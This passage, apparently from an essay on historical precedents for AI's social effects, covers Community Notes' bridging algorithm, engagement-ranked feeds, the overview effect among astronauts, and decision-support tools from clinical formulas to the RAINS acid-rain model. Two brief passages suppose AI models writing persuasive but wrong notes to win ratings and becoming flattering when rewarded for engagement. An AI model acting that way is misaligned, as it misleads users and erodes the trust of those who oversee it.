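2. A program tries to predict every rating with one formula: rating = B + N + (V × W). B is a baseline that covers the average rating and how generous this rater is. N is how helpful the note is to people in general. V is the rater's viewpoint and W is the note's slant.
3. The program chooses the numbers that fit all the ratings best. Nobody tells it who is on the left or right. It infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom.
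4. It penalises high values of N more heavily than high values of V and W. If shared politics can explain why people liked a note, the note gets little credit for being helpful.
5. X shows the note to everyone if N is above roughly 0.4 and the note passes some further checks, including a minimum number of ratings.

Suppose that B is 0.5 for everyone, and that raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. The first group gives a note 1 and the second gives it 0. The formula fits if W is 0.5 and N is 0, because 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden, even if the first group is nine times as large and 90 per cent of raters therefore liked it. If both groups give another note 1, the formula fits with W at 0 and N at 0.5, and X shows it. (The penalties would make the real values of N somewhat smaller.)

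The method addresses people's distrust of fact-checkers from the opposing side by showing a note only when both sides support it. But it measures agreement rather than truth, so it will show a false note that both sides like and may reject a true one that embarrasses one side.

The Community Notes that appear on X seem to be accurate. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, checked 205 of them and judged 97.5 per cent entirely correct. Vaccines have a large scientific literature to cite, so notes on other subjects may be less accurate.

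Community Notes do worse on speed and reach. More than nine in ten notes never win enough agreement to appear, and those that do often arrive after most people have seen the post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that a note cut later reposts by 46 per cent, but reposts over the whole life of the post by only about 12 per cent. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that the programme had reduced the spread of misleading posts overall, and suggested that the notes came too late.

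In July 2025 X began to let AI systems write notes, while people continued to rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. An AI system can draft a note within minutes and can cover obscure posts that volunteers would ignore. The ratings can also train it to write notes that both sides accept. But the drafts still have to wait for human raters, and if AI produces many more notes than before, each may get less of their attention. Li and colleagues also warn that a system trained on ratings could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Raters would then need to be good at checking claims themselves, an ability people also need to keep if they are to oversee AI.

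### The medium or the pursuit of attention

There are two common explanations for this mixed record. The first is the medium itself. When anyone can publish to everyone at almost no cost, officials can hide less, liars reach more people, and both encyclopedia writers and violent nationalists find collaborators. The second is a later business decision. Platforms funded by advertising rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely users are to click, reply or keep scrolling, and the most engaging posts may not be the most informative.

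The timing suggests that the medium itself, rather than feed algorithms, lowered trust in government. Twitter did not introduce its feed algorithm until 2016, yet Guriev and colleagues found that mobile internet lowered confidence in governments by a fairly stable amount throughout 2008–2017. The internet can also expose corruption without an algorithm. American polarisation was rising well before 2016 too, but it rose fastest among people who hardly used social media, which counts against both the medium and the algorithm as explanations.

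The attention explanation works better for what people see and feel once they are on a platform. Changing how posts were ranked changed opinions in one experiment on X and hostility in another. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports an experiment in which other ways of ranking posts did better than ranking by engagement, and quotes the researcher Jason Burton's conclusion that feeds need not "divide or mislead people". Wikipedia is a website like Facebook but has no advertising or feed, and it has turned out very differently. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Wikipedia also has strict rules about sources and attracts people who enjoy following them.

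But the link between attention and hostility is weaker than critics of the platforms often assume. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Hiding the hostile posts did not significantly reduce how much people used X. In the six-month trial, people with the alternative feeds spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and about 20 seconds a day more on X. If these results hold at scale, platforms could make their feeds a little less divisive with almost no loss of use, though people with the alternative feeds also reported more bad experiences.

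The most plausible reading is that the internet itself caused most of the change in trust and made cooperation easier for good and bad groups alike, while ranking content by engagement added a smaller amount of harm that designers could remove. Neither explains most of the growth in American polarisation.

The two explanations predict different effects from AI. If the medium matters most, the effects will come from answers being easy for everyone to get, whatever AI developers intend. People would learn more about institutions that have something to hide and trust them less. Any group that struggles to organise would find it easier, including the cartels and plotters that Forethought worries about. Better-behaved models would change this only slightly, and societies would have to adapt through new institutions, as Europe eventually did after the arrival of print.

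If the pursuit of attention matters most, AI's effects will depend on how developers make money and what they train their models to maximise. An assistant would tend to become flattering if its developer earns more the longer people talk to it, and less so if people pay for it to get their work done. The same model could then make one company's customers better informed and another's worse informed. Regulators and buyers could check whether a company rewards its model for accuracy or for users' approval.

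The experiment on X suggests they should check early. Turning off the algorithm did not undo its effects, because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. Habits formed with a badly designed AI assistant could likewise persist after the design is fixed, especially if people have let it choose which other sources they trust.

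## Seeing Earth from space: what astronauts report and what changes

Spaceflight is the only one of the four precedents that mainly concerns what people value. Some people who have seen Earth from space say it made them care more about humanity and the planet as a whole.

The American writer Frank White named the experience the overview effect in a 1987 book. He described it as a realisation, on seeing Earth from orbit or the Moon, that everything on the planet belongs together and humans share one destiny. White believes the sight itself produces this response, whatever the viewer's culture, and he takes it as a sign that humanity should settle space. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Earth Month the Overview Effect* describes a sense of connection to humanity "irrespective of borders or politics, religion or history". Michael Collins, who flew to the Moon on Apollo 11, wrote that if political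 leaders could see their planet from 100,000 miles away, "their outlook would be fundamentally changed", according to Scientific American's *‘Moon joy’ and the overview effect*.

Seeing Earth from space would reduce conflict only if it changed a leader's outlook and the new outlook changed what a government does. Nearly all the research is about the first step, and most of it relies on what astronauts report.

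### What astronauts remember

White drew on memoirs, speeches and his own interviews with 22 people who had been to space. The broadcaster KQ2 reports that he began developing the idea before he spoke to any astronauts about it. He then gathered accounts that fitted it, so his book can show that some astronauts feel this way but not how many.

For *Positive psychological outcomes of spaceflight*, Ihle, Ritsher and Kanas (2006) sent an anonymous questionnaire about personal growth to 175 people who had flown in space, and 39 replied. All 39 said they had reacted positively to being in space, most strongly to Earth's beauty and fragility. Voski (2019), in *The Ecological Significance of the Overview Effect*, adds that 25 of the 39 (64 per cent) said they had become more involved in environmental causes. People unmoved by the flight were probably less likely to reply. If none of the 136 who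 didn't reply had become more involved, the true share would be 14 per cent. The answers also did not vary with how long people had spent in space, which is a little surprising if the view causes the change, though a brief view may be enough.

Voski interviewed 13 retired astronauts and one space tourist about their views and habits before their first flight and in 2019. Voski judged that eight had experienced a strong overview effect and seven had strongly changed their attitudes to the environment. Voski also judged that five had changed their behaviour strongly and seven moderately. Some had installed solar panels or given up meat, and many lectured on the environment to audiences who came because the speaker had been to space.

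But they all described their earlier selves from memory, in one case after more than fifty years, and the world had changed in the meantime. Five of them drove electric or plug-in cars, which hardly anyone could have bought when most of the group first flew. Jeff Hoffman, who first flew in 1985 and now cycles to work, told Voski that he didn't make his changes "because of spaceflight". Voski concluded that spaceflight seldom changed behaviour directly and more often strengthened attitudes that people acted on later.

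Psychologists usually explain the experience as an intense form of awe. In 2016 Yaden and colleagues examined existing accounts by astronauts and linked them to awe and to self-transcendence, the feeling of being part of something larger than oneself. *Measuring transformative virtual reality experiences in children’s drawings* cites their paper for the claim that the effect is long-lasting and more powerful than ordinary awe. Accounts like these are good evidence that the experience was intense, but much weaker evidence that it changed anyone permanently, because they rely on the astronauts' own belief that they have changed.

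### Values before and after a flight

The psychologist Peter Suedfeld and his colleagues counted references to values in 125 astronaut autobiographies, interviews and oral histories. After returning, astronauts referred more often to spirituality, universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature) and power (in the sense of social recognition). This seems to offer some support for White, but autobiographers describe the years before a flight with hindsight, and they know what readers hope to hear.

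In *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, Sandal and Smith (2026) avoided the problem of hindsight by questioning astronauts before, during and after their missions. They gave 12 men a standard values questionnaire about two months before a stay of four to seven months on the station, roughly every 30 days in orbit, and again 7 to 10 days after landing. Universalism ranked first both before and after the flight, and its importance did not change significantly in between. The one notable difference after landing was that power no longer ranked last.

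The men's concern for benevolence, meaning the welfare of the people close to them, also fell until about the middle of the mission, then began to recover. Power and pleasure mattered more to them over the same months. Being in orbit did not prevent the ordinary strains of living with colleagues.

This was the first study to measure astronauts' values during real missions, but it is a weak test of White's claim. Ten of the 12 men had been in space before, so the view might have changed them years earlier, and universalism could not rise in rank because it was already first. Twelve people are also too few to detect a modest change. Sandal and Smith suggest that Suedfeld's group may have found more because some of its material dated from long after the flight. If so, either the change takes years to develop or astronauts come to overstate it as they retell their experience.

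### Earth in a headset

Researchers can randomly assign people to see a simulation of Earth from space, which they can't do with spaceflight itself. *Observing the earth from space* (van Horen, Meijers and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with students that tested whether a virtual-reality view of Earth changed behaviour as well as feelings.

In the first experiment, 145 students spent seven minutes watching Earth from space, flying through stars without seeing Earth, or doing puzzles about space on paper. They then decided how much of a possible €25 prize they would give to a nature charity. Those who had seen Earth offered €13.75 on average, compared with €15.01 after the stars and €14.36 after the puzzles. They felt no more connected to Earth than the others did, and chose no more sustainable products in a shopping task. None of the differences was significant.

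The second experiment had 304 students, lasted 15 minutes and compared three versions of the view with two control groups.

| What the students did | Donation out of €25 | Connection to nature (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Watched Earth, with music and a voice | €16.13 | 4.60 |
| Watched Earth, with music | €12.23 | 4.45 |
| Watched Earth, without music | €11.96 | 4.32 |
| Watched moving patterns | €13.20 | 4.32 |
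| Read news articles | €13.26 | 4.43 |

The students who heard the voice gave about €3 more than the control groups, but the difference could be due to chance. The voice also read a meditation on how humans are related to Earth, so the words may have mattered more than the view. Without the voice, students who saw Earth gave slightly less than those who saw moving patterns. Two, four and six days later, the researchers asked all the students what they had eaten, and found no difference in how much meat or dairy the groups ate.

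The simulation did make students feel as if they were in space, and van Horen and colleagues cite other studies in which similar videos reliably produced awe. In one of those studies, people took more flyers about plastic pollution after seeing an awe-inspiring virtual nature scene, but not after seeing an awe-inspiring view of Earth from space. Apparently, people can find the view moving without changing their behavior much.

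These experiments could have missed a small effect. The first had enough students to detect only a medium-sized effect, and the second a somewhat smaller one. Fifteen minutes in a headset is also a poor substitute for weeks in orbit. The results are stronger evidence against plans to give the public an inexpensive version of the overview effect than against the astronauts' own accounts.

### Bimm's doubts

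The space historian Jordan Bimm thinks the overview effect owes more to culture than to human nature. He told Scientific American that it may be "one cultural interpretation that we’re mistaking for a natural phenomenon". White's idea is now so well known that astronauts go to space expecting to feel the effect, and interviewers expect to hear about it afterward.

They also have reasons to keep quiet about anything worse, since an astronaut who admits to fear or low spirits may lose the next flight. *Psychology of Space Exploration* (Vakoch, 2011), a collection of essays published by NASA, describes how the agency stopped researchers from gathering data on astronauts' performance in the early 1960s, and how astronauts' reluctance to take part in psychological research then turned into hostility. Voski's interviewees had less to lose because they had retired, but most of the earlier testimony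 came from a profession in which sounding cheerful was an advantage.

Bimm's most interesting evidence predates human spaceflight. In the 1950s, American military pilots began to describe a sense of physical separation from Earth at high altitude, which they called "break-off". In a study published in 1957, 48 of 137 Navy and Marine pilots said they had felt it. Some found it peaceful, but others felt lonely or insecure and wanted to fly lower. In an Italian survey a year later, 52 of 388 jet pilots reported the feeling. Nobody suggested that it could lead to world peace, and military doctors worried that a pilot in this state might freeze at the controls.

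These pilots were often alone and flew far too low to see the whole planet, so break-off doesn't refute White. But he claims that even airline passengers can have a mild overview effect, so by his account the pilots should have had it too. The doctors asked about separation and White asked about unity, and each heard about the feeling they asked about. Both feelings are probably real, and how common each one seems depends partly on who is asking.

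People report similar changes without seeing Earth from above. Some who spend the winter at Antarctic bases describe personal growth, according to Vakoch's collection. Divers who live for weeks near the sea floor have described a shift in outlook that psychologists call the "underview effect". In UC Press' *What the Artemis II astronauts revealed about awe in space*, an astronaut who orbited the Moon recalls that while both Earth and the Sun were out of sight, a sky packed with stars gave him "some pretty profound thoughts". Isolation, danger and years of preparation for a single goal may explain much of what astronauts attribute to the view.

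### The same convictions, more strongly held

Jake Garn came closer than most people to testing Collins's idea, because he was a serving United States senator when he flew on the Space Shuttle in 1985. He felt a bond with people everywhere, and told White that Russians, Nicaraguans and Canadians all just wanted to raise and educate their children. But he also saw a "vast difference" between democratic countries and "controlled" ones, and the flight made him feel "even more strongly" that Americans had a duty to help others to be free. A Soviet official who saw Earth from space would probably not have drawn the same conclusion.

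The Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II mission in April 2026. He told NASA's administrator that seeing Earth from the far side "really just bent your mind", as KQ2 reports. But at a press event during the same flight, he said that being in space had not changed his perspective. He had believed before the flight that Earth was fragile and that people should help one another, and the view "absolutely reaffirms that".

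Two of Voski's interviewees doubted that humans were causing climate change, and seeing Earth from space did not change their minds. One of them, Jim Wetherbee, had flown six times. The space tourist Richard Garriott told Voski that astronauts bring to the job "the same biases they had from before".

In July 2022 Russia's space agency published pictures of three cosmonauts, who had been on the International Space Station for more than three months, holding the flags of two separatist regions of Ukraine that Russian forces were then fighting to control. They may have been following orders, in which case the pictures don't show what they privately felt. But that would be an even bigger problem for Collins's hope, because people do not always act on their moral beliefs, especially when they work for a government at war. Russians and Americans kept running the station together after the invasion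 of Ukraine, but they had good reason to do so without any change of heart, since neither side could easily operate it alone.

*Artemis and the Overview Effect* (White, 2026) praises the Artemis II crew by contrasting their talk of love and unity with the war and hopelessness on the ground. But several hundred people had seen Earth from space by then, and the contrast was as sharp as ever.

### Did photographs of Earth do what astronauts could not?

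The best case for a wider effect comes from photographs. In December 1968 the crew of Apollo 8 photographed Earth rising over the Moon, and in 1972 the crew of Apollo 17 took the "Blue Marble", which shows the whole planet lit by the Sun. Millions of people saw these images. Voski quotes scholars who believe that they "galvanized the ecology movement" in the United States. The dates partly fit, since the Apollo 8 photograph came before the first Earth Day in April 1970 and the opening of the Environmental Protection Agency that December, but the "Blue Marble" came after both. If the photographs contributed to these events, seeing Earth from space helped change what a government did.

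The photographs may well have contributed to the environmental movement, but no one has found a way to separate their effect from everything else that was happening. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a book about pesticides, had alarmed the public in 1962, and a large oil spill fouled the Californian coast a month after the Apollo 8 photograph. The Blue Marble appeared two years after the Environmental Protection Agency opened. When Voski asked astronauts what had first made them care about the environment, they mentioned their families, Carson's book and Earth Day, and one mentioned the Apollo pictures.

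Domestic pollution was also an unusually favourable case. Voters could see and smell it, campaigners could use the photographs as a symbol, and a government could pass laws against it without trusting any other government. The pictures had no comparable success on problems that required states to trust one another. The superpowers signed arms-control agreements in the 1970s, but their combined nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. Two of Voski's interviewees doubted that the view from space could change people's behaviour much, because the ecological crisis had grown worse despite the Apollo pictures.

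Spaceflight therefore offers only a narrow lesson for AI. It gave a few people a strong experience, but nobody has shown that it changed what states do. AI could give moving experiences to far more people than rockets can. But photographs of Earth have already reached much of humanity without changing governments' reasons to distrust each other.

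## Decision-support tools before chatbots

Decision-support tools are the closest precedent for AI advice because they advised doctors, judges, analysts and diplomats who still made the final decisions. Many of the tools were more accurate than the people they advised, but those people often ignored them.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. An expert can weigh everything known about the case, or a fixed formula can combine a few facts, for example by adding a point for each earlier conviction and subtracting one for a steady job. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the experts.

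*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 studies that compared formulas with experts in predicting health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which favours the formula because it costs less.

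Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. An expert may weigh the same fact differently on Monday than on Friday, or give too much weight to one vivid detail. Experts also rarely find out what happened to the people they assessed, so they have few chances to learn from their mistakes.

Meehl accepted that an expert sometimes knows something the formula leaves out. If a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the expert knows he has just broken his leg, the expert should ignore the formula. But overruling yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overruled. If the formula is right 80 per cent of the time overall, the expert has to pick out cases where it is usually wrong, and information as decisive as a broken leg is rare.

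Most professionals kept using their own judgment. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) attribute this to several motives, including fear of losing work to computers, pride in professional skill and a feeling that formulas dehumanise patients. Incentives probably mattered at least as much. A clinic that predicts badly usually loses nothing, because nobody compares its predictions with what happened. Lenders, who lose money on bad loans, widely adopted credit-scoring formulas.

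### Why doctors ignore alerts

Most studies of formulas compared a formula with an expert working alone. Medicine has much better evidence on what happens when an expert receives a tool's advice. Hospital computers routinely warn doctors that a patient is allergic to a drug, or remind them that a vaccination is due. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials of such systems, with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 doctors and other providers. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In a typical control group, 39 per cent of patients received it, so with a system about 45 per cent would.

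The effect varied widely, and in the best quarter of the trials the gain was between 10 and 62 points. Gains were larger in children's medicine and where few patients had been getting the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation. Kwan and colleagues conclude that achieving a worthwhile improvement is still largely trial and error. The same group's 2010 review found typical gains of less than 5 points, so the typical gain changed little over a decade in which most American hospitals computerised their records.

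Patients' health changed even less than their care. In the 30 trials that counted results such as reaching a target blood pressure, the median gain was 0.3 points. Some of the recommended steps, such as documenting a diagnosis properly, are only loosely connected to health.

Doctors often don't use the systems at all. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, reviewed studies that had measured uptake and found an average of 34 per cent, as the blog Healthcare Economist reports. Only 12 per cent of otherwise eligible studies had measured uptake.

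One reason is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because there are too many of them. Suppose a system warns about 100 prescriptions, of which five are dangerous. A doctor who dismisses every warning unread saves time and is right 95 times, but lets the five dangerous prescriptions through. Making the system more sensitive may not help, because it could add many more false alarms than true ones. Only 19 of the 129 trials that Kwan and colleagues examined mentioned alert fatigue in their design.

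Other alerts do not address the doctor's main concern. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a message listing the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic. The hospital wants to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, but the doctor is afraid that a very sick patient will get worse. The doctor may know the guideline and still ignore it.

Alerts seem to work better if dismissing them takes some effort. Systems that made doctors record a reason for refusing the advice had gains 4.8 points larger than other systems, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to 9.6. Systems that let doctors carry out the advice on the same screen had gains 4.4 points larger. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013), an analysis of 162 trials, also found that systems were more likely to succeed if doctors had to give a reason for refusing the advice. Nobody assigned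 these features at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain the results. Requiring a reason for every trivial alert would also exhaust doctors even faster.

### How Kentucky's judges went back to their old ways

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must first put up money, known as bail. Risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Kentucky had used some kind of algorithm for these decisions since the 1970s, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. A 2011 law required judges to consider the score, and it recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. A judge could still demand money but had to give a reason, though a few words were enough.

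The law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases to measure the law's effects. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and an evaluation that stopped after a year would have missed most of the decline. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept.

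Stevenson found that even the early change only slightly increased the number of people released, since many defendants had previously got out by paying bail. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also increased somewhat. The reformers had hoped to jail fewer people without increasing crime, so it is debatable whether the judges' decisions improved.

Albright, an economist, used another feature of the reform to find out why judges had responded. In some cases between 2011 and 2013, judges received the same risk prediction as before but a different recommendation. Their decisions changed even though they had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge may end up in the news, but nobody finds out when a judge jails a person who would have done no harm.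 After the reform, a judge could point out that the official tool had recommended release.

This is the mechanism in Shulman's pandemic example, in which officials follow good advice because it protects them if things go wrong. The Kentucky case suggests that the mechanism is real but may not last. Nobody has established why the effect faded. Judges may have doubted that the score would protect them after a terrible crime, or they may have returned to old habits even though they had to fill in a form.

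Judges can also reject a tool's recommendations because they have a different purpose in mind. Virginia adopted risk scores for sentencing statewide in 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that many judges ignored the recommendations and that judges tended to be more lenient with young offenders than recommended. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which raises their scores, but many judges see youth as a reason for mercy, and a more accurate score would not change that.

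A tool can also make decisions look better founded without changing them. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically. A judge who cites the score only when he agrees with it gains some of its authority while deciding as he would have without it.

### An hour of training that made forecasters better

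The Good Judgment Project tried to improve forecasters as well as give them tools. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits four methods: training; teams and markets that rewarded careful thinking; elite teams of the best forecasters; and a better way of combining forecasts.

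The training took at most an hour. It taught people to start from a comparison class, for example by asking how often similar governments have fallen before asking whether this one will. It also covered common biases, how to revise a forecast when news arrives, and the value of averaging several estimates. The project randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, then scored their forecasts on 100 to 150 questions a year.

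The project measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result for each possible outcome, so lower is better. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the event happens and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it does not. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5.

Trained forecasters scored 10 to 12 per cent better than untrained ones in the first two years, and 6 to 7 per cent better in the last two. For an event that happened, a 10 per cent better score would mean forecasting a probability of about 71.5 per cent rather than 70. That gain is modest on one question, but it held up across hundreds of questions, which makes it large for an hour's lesson.

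The trained group was still ahead at the end of each nine-month season, using only what they had learned. Of the four precedents, this is the clearest evidence that teaching people to reason better can improve retained ability. Practice was not an adequate substitute for training, since returning participants were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, although people who made more forecasts on each question tended to do better.

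Nobody knows how long the benefit would last without reminders, because the project repeated the training every year. The participants were also unusual. About two-thirds of those in the last two years said they had some postgraduate education, and the analysis included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year. Less enthusiastic people might have benefited less from the training or forgotten more of it.

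The other methods improved accuracy without necessarily making individuals wiser. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that forecasters in teams shared information and questioned each other's reasons. Much of the benefit would therefore probably be lost if the team broke up. The project also moved the top 2 per cent of forecasters into elite teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that the best forecasters were better at spotting patterns, more open-minded and more willing to keep practising. Picking them out helps an institution but doesn't improve the other forecasters.

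Combining forecasts is entirely the institution's work. Suppose several people each put the chance of an event at 70 per cent, for different reasons. Someone who knew all their reasons would be more confident than any of them, so the project pushed the average away from 50 per cent, which Tetlock calls "extremizing" in a class published by Edge (2015). One simple way to do this is to square the odds, so that 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. Tetlock adds that his team also had a far better project manager than its rivals.

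### Accurate forecasts that the agencies did not use

The American intelligence agencies had paid for this research, and from 2010 they also ran their own prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a price of 0.60 implied a 60 per cent chance. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. These forecasts were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports, but less accurate than those produced by the Good Judgment Project's methods.

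Neither had much effect on what the agencies told policymakers. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one official's estimate that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market over its lifetime, or roughly two a year. The market's funding ran out in 2020. The agencies circulated the project's training module to analysts, but none of the officials interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to include forecasts made with the project's methods in finished reports.

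Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people from intelligence, defence and diplomacy who knew these programmes, and sorted their explanations into five groups. An answer could count towards more than one group.

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including the lack of any career reward for using the forecasts | 15 |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 14 |
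| Doubt or ignorance about how accurate the forecasts were | 12 |
| Difficulty or lack of time | 2 |
| Distrust of a method that people could not follow | 2 |

No office had the job of getting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a finished system was outside its mission. The market also threatened some staff, because it gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior one's. One interviewee thought middle managers feared numerical forecasts because such forecasts would leave a record of who had been wrong.

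Policymakers did not ask for the forecasts. One interviewee argued that few big decisions depend on whether a risk is 20 per cent or 40 per cent. This is sometimes true, but the difference would matter if the risk were war. A better complaint was that the market produced numbers without reasons. An official who reads that a coup has become more likely also wants to know who is plotting it and what might stop them.

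Only two interviewees mentioned distrust of an opaque method, which is surprising because people often raise this objection to algorithms. But Samotin and colleagues think the interviewees might have formed stronger views on this if the agencies had used the tools more widely. They also note that the interviewees' explanations for why the tools failed are opinions and may be wrong. Even so, the failure itself is hard to dispute, and a more accurate AI forecaster would face most of the same obstacles.

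### How a mining model helped India and the United States

Computer models have been more influential in some treaty negotiations, where no side could impose its own figures. In the 1970s, around 150 countries were negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea, including rules for mining lumps of metal ore from the deep ocean floor. India, speaking for poorer countries, proposed that mining companies pay an initial fee of $60 million per site. The United States wanted no initial fee. According to Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981), delegates then learned that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a model of the economics of seabed mining, which could calculate how any system of charges would affect a company's profits.

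The Indian delegate learned from the model that the fee, due about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining practically impossible, and he agreed to reconsider. The American delegates, who had relied mostly on information from mining companies, learned from it that the companies could afford some initial fee, so they changed their position too.

The date of payment mattered because companies and governments value early money differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs a return of 15 per cent a year and the international authority collecting the fee needs only 8 per cent. Paying $60 million now costs the company as much as paying about $121 million in five years (60 × 1.15⁵ ≈ 121), while the authority values $60 million now as much as about $88 million in five years. Both would therefore prefer a payment of between $88 million and $121 million in five years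 to the immediate fee. In Fearon's terms, the model revealed a bargaining range that both sides had overlooked while they argued about a single number.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations that used models. Sebenius found that negotiators can use a model that seems independent and credible to identify possible gains for both sides and as neutral ground for testing proposals. It can also help them save face, because they can attribute a change of position to the model instead of appearing to concede to an opponent. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, delegates eventually reached what the publisher of *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) calls a "sophisticated agreement" on the finances of mining.

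The model's forecast for the industry was far too optimistic. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) observed that the economic prospects for seabed mining were already getting worse, and no company mined the deep seabed commercially in the twentieth century. The model still helped, which fits the earlier point that a shared forecast can make agreement possible even if it is wrong.

The American government then rejected the treaty. On 2 March 1981, as delegates gathered in New York for what many hoped would be the final session, the new Reagan administration announced that it was not ready to conclude the agreement. Richardson, who had led the American delegation under the previous president, recalls in *Law in the Making* the "consternation" this caused. In 1982 the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against.

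The administration objected to the whole system for governing the seabed more than to the size of the fees. It did not want an international authority to control access to the minerals, run its own mining enterprise or make companies sell it their technology. A model of mining profits could not resolve a dispute over who ought to own the ocean floor. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash, and this case shows that two sides can agree on much of the numerical analysis before that happens.

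### What the acid-rain model could and could not decide

European governments used a different model, called RAINS, to negotiate cuts in the pollution that causes acid rain. Researchers built it in the 1980s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which had members on both sides of the Cold War. It worked in four steps:

1. It estimated how much sulphur each country would emit, and what each further cut would cost there.
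2. It used weather data to calculate how much of each country's sulphur would fall on every part of Europe.
3. It compared these amounts with critical loads, the most that local soils and lakes could absorb without lasting damage.
4. It searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a chosen target.

The last step often gave unexpected results. Suppose half of country A's sulphur falls on a threatened forest but only a tenth of country B's does, and cutting emissions by a tonne costs €200 in A and €300 in B. Keeping one tonne off the forest then costs €400 in A (2 × €200) and €3,000 in B (10 × €300). Requiring the same percentage cut from both countries would waste a lot of money.

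In 1985, before governments relied on the RAINS model, 21 of them agreed to a flat 30 per cent cut in sulphur. The 1994 Oslo agreement set a different limit for each country. Negotiators used RAINS to find the cheapest way to close 60 per cent of the gap between existing pollution and critical loads, and used the result as the starting point for bargaining. Governments could check the figures for their own countries and ask for new runs, so they argued about assumptions they could all see.

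But RAINS could not determine how much of the gap governments should close, because that depended on how much they were willing to pay to protect forests and lakes. It also minimised Europe's total bill without accounting for whether the countries with the largest bills could afford them. Governments settled those matters by bargaining. Britain, for example, accepted a cut of about the size the model had calculated but won an extra ten years to make it.

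Sulphur emissions in Europe have since fallen sharply. Most of the fall can't be credited to RAINS, because heavy industry in the former communist countries collapsed after 1989 and many power stations switched from coal to gas. But RAINS did change what governments agreed to, which most decision-support tools have not done.

### Why people followed some tools and not others

Accuracy does not explain which tools changed decisions. The intelligence market was accurate, but almost nobody cited it, while the seabed model influenced both sides even though the industry it forecast did not develop. Three other factors seem to have mattered more.

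| Tool | Did users gain by following it? | Who trusted it? | Did it have a place in the procedure? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital alerts | Seldom | Mixed | Yes, but easy to dismiss | Small on average, very uneven |
| Kentucky risk scores | Some protection from blame | Mixed | Yes, by law | Large at first, then more than half lost |
| Intelligence forecasts | No, and some feared them | Few analysts or policymakers | No | About two citations a year |
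| Seabed model | Yes, if they wanted a treaty | Both main groups of countries | Informally | Agreement on fees, then American rejection |
| RAINS | Yes, if they wanted a treaty | Governments in East and West | Yes, as a starting point | Different limits for each country |

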